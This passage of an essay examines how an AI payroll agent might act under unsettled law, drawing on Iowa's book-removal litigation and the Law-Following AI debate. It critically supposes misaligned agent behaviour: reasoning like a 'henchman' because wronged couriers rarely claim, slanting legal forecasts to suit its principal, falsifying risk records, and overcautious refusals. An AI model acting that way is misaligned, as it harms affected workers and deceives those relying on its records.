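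On 6 April, three Eighth Circuit judges lifted the second order too (*Penguin Random House v. Robbins*, 2026). They treated a school library as part of the curriculum, which lets the state restrict its contents for legitimate educational reasons. They also rejected the complaint that the law was too ill-defined to apply, because it refers to six kinds of sex act that Iowa's code already defines. In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Win for Iowa Parents after Court Decisions* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General called the result a victory for parental rights and local control.

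The state can now enforce the law, but the judges found only that the challengers were unlikely to win, and sent the case back for a full decision. In July the publishers narrowed their claim to the nine books. They say the April ruling limits the law to "reasonably detailed descriptions of specific sex acts". The judges did call the definitions of the acts detailed, but they didn't say how detailed a passage in a book has to be. The question Mason City put to ChatGPT is still unanswered for a book like *Nineteen Minutes*.

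### A payroll entry with two possible mistakes

An agent may face the same problem with nobody checking each answer. Suppose a delivery company uses an agent to run its payroll. By Friday, the agent must enter a new courier as a contractor or an employee, the only options the software accepts. The company's lawyer thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would find the courier to be an employee.

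If the agent wrongly enters "contractor", the company will owe $30,000 in back pay, taxes and penalties. If it wrongly enters "employee", the company will have spent $6,000 on taxes and benefits it didn't owe. The expected loss from each label is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability.

| Label entered | Chance that it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 40% | $30,000 | $12,000 |
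| Employee | 60% | $6,000 | $3,600 |

"Employee" is the cheaper entry even though it is probably wrong. If p is the chance that the worker is found to be an employee, the two labels have the same expected cost when 30,000p = 6,000(1 − p), which gives p = 1/6. Above that, "employee" has the lower expected cost.

The tiny-house owner's break-even point was the permit fee divided by the fine, because she would pay the fee whether or not the law required it. The company loses its $6,000 only if the courier is a contractor, so its calculation also has to include the chance of that.

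All three inputs are guesses, but the result is more sensitive to the two costs than to the lawyer's 40% estimate. That estimate could fall to 20% without changing the result. But if a wrong "contractor" entry cost $15,000 and a wrong "employee" entry cost $10,000, the break-even point would rise to 40% and the calculation would no longer favour either label. An agent should therefore report both its answer and the input values at which that answer would change.

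The mistakes may also come all at once. If the company has 200 couriers on the same terms, one ruling could settle the status of all of them. The company then faces a 40% chance of losing $6 million, which might bankrupt it, and an average doesn't show that risk.

More fundamentally, the sum includes only the company's money. A courier with the wrong label may work while ill because they get no sick pay, and money that arrives two years later doesn't undo that. The table also omits that some couriers would rather be contractors.

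Leaving the courier's losses out of the calculation can reverse the answer. Suppose only one wrongly classified courier in ten ever makes a claim. The company's expected loss from "contractor" falls to 0.4 × 0.1 × $30,000, or $1,200, which is less than the $3,600 for "employee". The courier has the same legal rights as before, and the company saves money only because most couriers won't enforce them.

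For these reasons the agent can do the arithmetic but should leave the choice to someone at the company who is accountable for it. That person can weigh losses that have no agreed value, and can explain the decision to the courier, change it, or defend it in court. Mason City had someone in that position. When the writer of *Friday Night Lights* objected in public, Exman reread the book and put it back. She could do that because the decision was hers, even though the first answer had come from ChatGPT.

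### What the agent can do before Friday

Asking first is usually best if someone can answer in time. The payroll manager may know a decisive fact, such as whether the courier also delivers for other clients under a business name. If the law is unsettled, the manager can't resolve it but can decide how the company will deal with it. A good request includes what is undecided and what the system will do if nobody replies: "I haven't entered a status for the new courier, because courts here haven't settled whether couriers like this one are employees. We estimate that wrongly entering 'contractor' would cost $30,000 and wrongly entering 'employee' would cost $6,000. Which should I use? If I don't hear from you by noon on Friday, I'll follow your standing instruction to enter 'employee' and mark it for review."

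An agent that asked a manager about all 200 couriers would soon get careless replies. The manager can instead give one standing instruction for unsettled cases, and the agent can then ask only about couriers whose facts are unusual.

The agent may also be able to take a reversible step. It could pay the courier for this week's deliveries, leave the annual tax form until later and set aside money for a possible correction. Mason City similarly stored the books instead of throwing them away, so three of them could go back. But a step that is easy for an institution to reverse can still permanently deprive someone else of an opportunity. Grace Van Gundy, one of the people suing in Iowa, wanted to borrow *Nineteen Minutes* during her last year at Urbandale High School. She has since left, so returning the book to the school's library would be too late for her.

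Following the stricter rule means choosing the label that carries more duties, which for payroll is "employee". This protects the company from the larger loss and gives the courier sick pay in the meantime. In Iowa, caution hurt the students it was meant to serve. Penguin Random House alleges that state officials told districts to err on the side of caution, and that schools removed books the law didn't cover because they feared punishment. One district removed *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which avoided a penalty for the school but deprived its students of the book.

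There may be no single stricter rule. A public school may break state law if it keeps too many books, or violate the constitutional right to free speech if it removes too many. Before an agent treats one label as the safe choice, it should check whom the label protects and whether acting on it could break another law.

Recording the assumption takes little effort and can accompany any of these steps. The payroll entry could carry a note such as "Employee, provisional. No binding ruling; approved by the payroll manager; review if the appeal court decides the pending case." Without the note, next year's auditor will see only "employee", and other software may copy the label as a fact. The Nevada school district in Iowa showed some of its doubt by publishing a list of books it had removed because they "may violate" the law. The agent should also tell the courier which status it has entered and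 how to dispute it, because a record that only the company can read doesn't help the courier.

An agent can also decline, but if it refuses to enter any label, the courier may not get paid on Friday. It is often better to refuse only part of the task. The agent could make the payment and leave a person to sign any declaration about the courier's status, because the signatory has to vouch for it. Refusing the whole task makes more sense when the action would do serious, irreparable harm, or when the agent could finish only by entering something false.

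For the payroll case, these options suggest that the agent should first ask while there is time, then pay the courier under the label the manager chose in advance for doubtful cases, noting that the label is provisional. If the manager never chose one, the agent should pay in whatever way commits the company least and keep asking.

### When the operator prefers one label

Suppose the company instructs the agent to enter every courier as a contractor because that is cheaper. That motive doesn't make the entry wrong. The lawyer thinks "contractor" is more likely to be correct, and a business may act on a reasonable view of unsettled law and defend it if challenged. If the agent refused, it would be imposing its own answer to a question no court has decided.

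The position has to rest on facts, though. If the contract forbids couriers from sending substitutes, the agent can't record that they may, even if that would strengthen the company's case. It could tell the manager, "I can enter these couriers as contractors and attach the company's reasons. I can't record that they may send substitutes, because their contract forbids it."

What the agent tells the courier matters just as much. It can say how the company classifies the courier but should not present that as settled law, or the courier may give up a claim that has a 40% chance of success. If the courier asks whether the status can be challenged, the agent should say that it can, even if the company would prefer the courier not to know, because silence can also mislead. The agent doesn't have to argue the courier's case, but it should not deceive the courier to protect the company.

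A company might tell an AI agent to list a courier as a contractor on a tax return and as an employee on an insurance form, choosing the cheaper label each time. This could be lawful, since the two forms may apply different legal tests. If the tests are the same, the company is making incompatible claims to two authorities, and the agent should ask for an explanation before filing either form.

The agent should also notice if an instruction changes the estimate instead of the decision. A manager can classify a worker as a contractor despite a 40% risk of misclassification. But a manager who tells the agent to record that risk as 5%, without any new fact or legal source, is asking it to falsify a record that a later reviewer would rely on.

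### Law-Following AI and unclear law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They argue for this especially in high-stakes work such as government, and for central parts of constitutional and criminal law. They don't expect agents to obey every law perfectly, and they are unsure how far the requirement should extend to private business. Their proposal therefore applies more clearly to a public school's removal of books, where constitutional rights are at stake, than to a private company's payroll entry.

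They contrast law-following agents with what they call "AI henchmen". A henchman obeys the law only when breaking it would do too much harm to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. They compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit. An agent that entered "contractor" because only one courier in ten would ever make a claim would be reasoning like a henchman.

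*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of the proposal, explains that it builds on the law of agency, which holds human agents responsible for their own illegal acts. A payroll clerk who falsifies a tax form on the boss's orders can't pass all the blame to the boss. But the comparison is incomplete, because the law places duties on people and companies, and an AI agent is neither. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) accepts that telling an AI to follow the law is at present like telling cows to follow it, and proposes that legislatures give AI agents legal duties without rights. The AI payroll agent doesn't need to wait for that, since the company already has duties and the agent can ask whether the entry would breach them.

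An agent may have to act when nobody knows what the law requires. *Law-Following AI* considers letting an agent rely on its own legal reasoning, but warns that the agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. This would be worse than a single lawyer doing the same, because copies of the agent could act on the same theory in thousands of companies.

The authors find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. This ties the agent to people with authority to settle the question. The approach doesn't work well for rules that seldom reach a court, including many that bind government officials, and it needs limits on what the agent may take into account. An agent that planned to bribe the judge or hide evidence could correctly predict a win, but that wouldn't make its conduct any more legal.

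They compare this with how US federal judges apply unsettled state law. The judges predict how the state's highest court would decide, but they would not base the prediction on a rumour that one of its members takes bribes. The payroll agent's 40% should likewise be the chance that a court would classify the courier as an employee after hearing both sides on accurate facts. The estimate should not fall because the courier can't afford a lawyer.

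Even a prediction of that kind doesn't settle whether the agent should act. The article leaves open how much legal risk an agent may run, though it suggests that some risk is probably acceptable. People can't always foresee how a law will apply, and the article says legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. A rule against any action that might be illegal would paralyse the payroll agent, because neither label is certain to be right.

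They also want a way to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation, but don't provide one. Developers could test for the difference by giving an agent the same facts while changing whom it works for. If it puts the chance that the courier will be found to be an employee at 40% when it works for the company and at 70% when it works for the courier's union, it is shifting its estimate to suit its principal's interests. The agent can argue differently for each side, as two lawyers would, but it should give both the same forecast.

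Another danger is that one judge could redirect every law-following agent at once. The paper suggests sending disputes about the law that governs these agents to panels of randomly chosen judges. Acting quickly on rulings could also be a problem. In the Iowa case, courts blocked enforcement of the book restrictions twice and allowed it again twice in under three years. Agents that updated every library catalogue after each ruling might have restored and removed the same books twice.

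Other writers doubt that obeying the law is enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that law is often ambiguous, inconsistent and contested, and covers only a small part of what a community values. *Law-Following AI* replies that legal disputes, unlike ethical ones, at least have established procedures for resolving them. This is a good reason to defer to a ruling once it exists, but it helps the payroll agent less on Friday, before the procedure has finished.

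*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that an agent that accepted the law as a standard for its own conduct might respect the spirit of a rule as well as its wording. That would help against an employer who adds a contract clause only to make couriers look self-employed. But people can disagree about the spirit too. Exman was confident that her screening honoured the spirit of the Iowa law. According to Penguin Random House, the governor and the chair of the state House education committee said the law was aimed at pornography, a label that fits *Beloved* poorly. An agent following their account of the law's purpose would have kept books that the text might have led it to remove.

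Law-following AI is still debated, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it "plausibly desirable". One of the harder objections is that agents could be too obedient. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that systems which never contest an entrenched interpretation would also cause problems. If every payroll agent entered "employee" whenever the risk passed one in six, few disputes about couriers would reach a court, and the agents' label would become entrenched. An agent can leave the question open by applying a position that a responsible person has openly taken and telling the courier how to challenge it.
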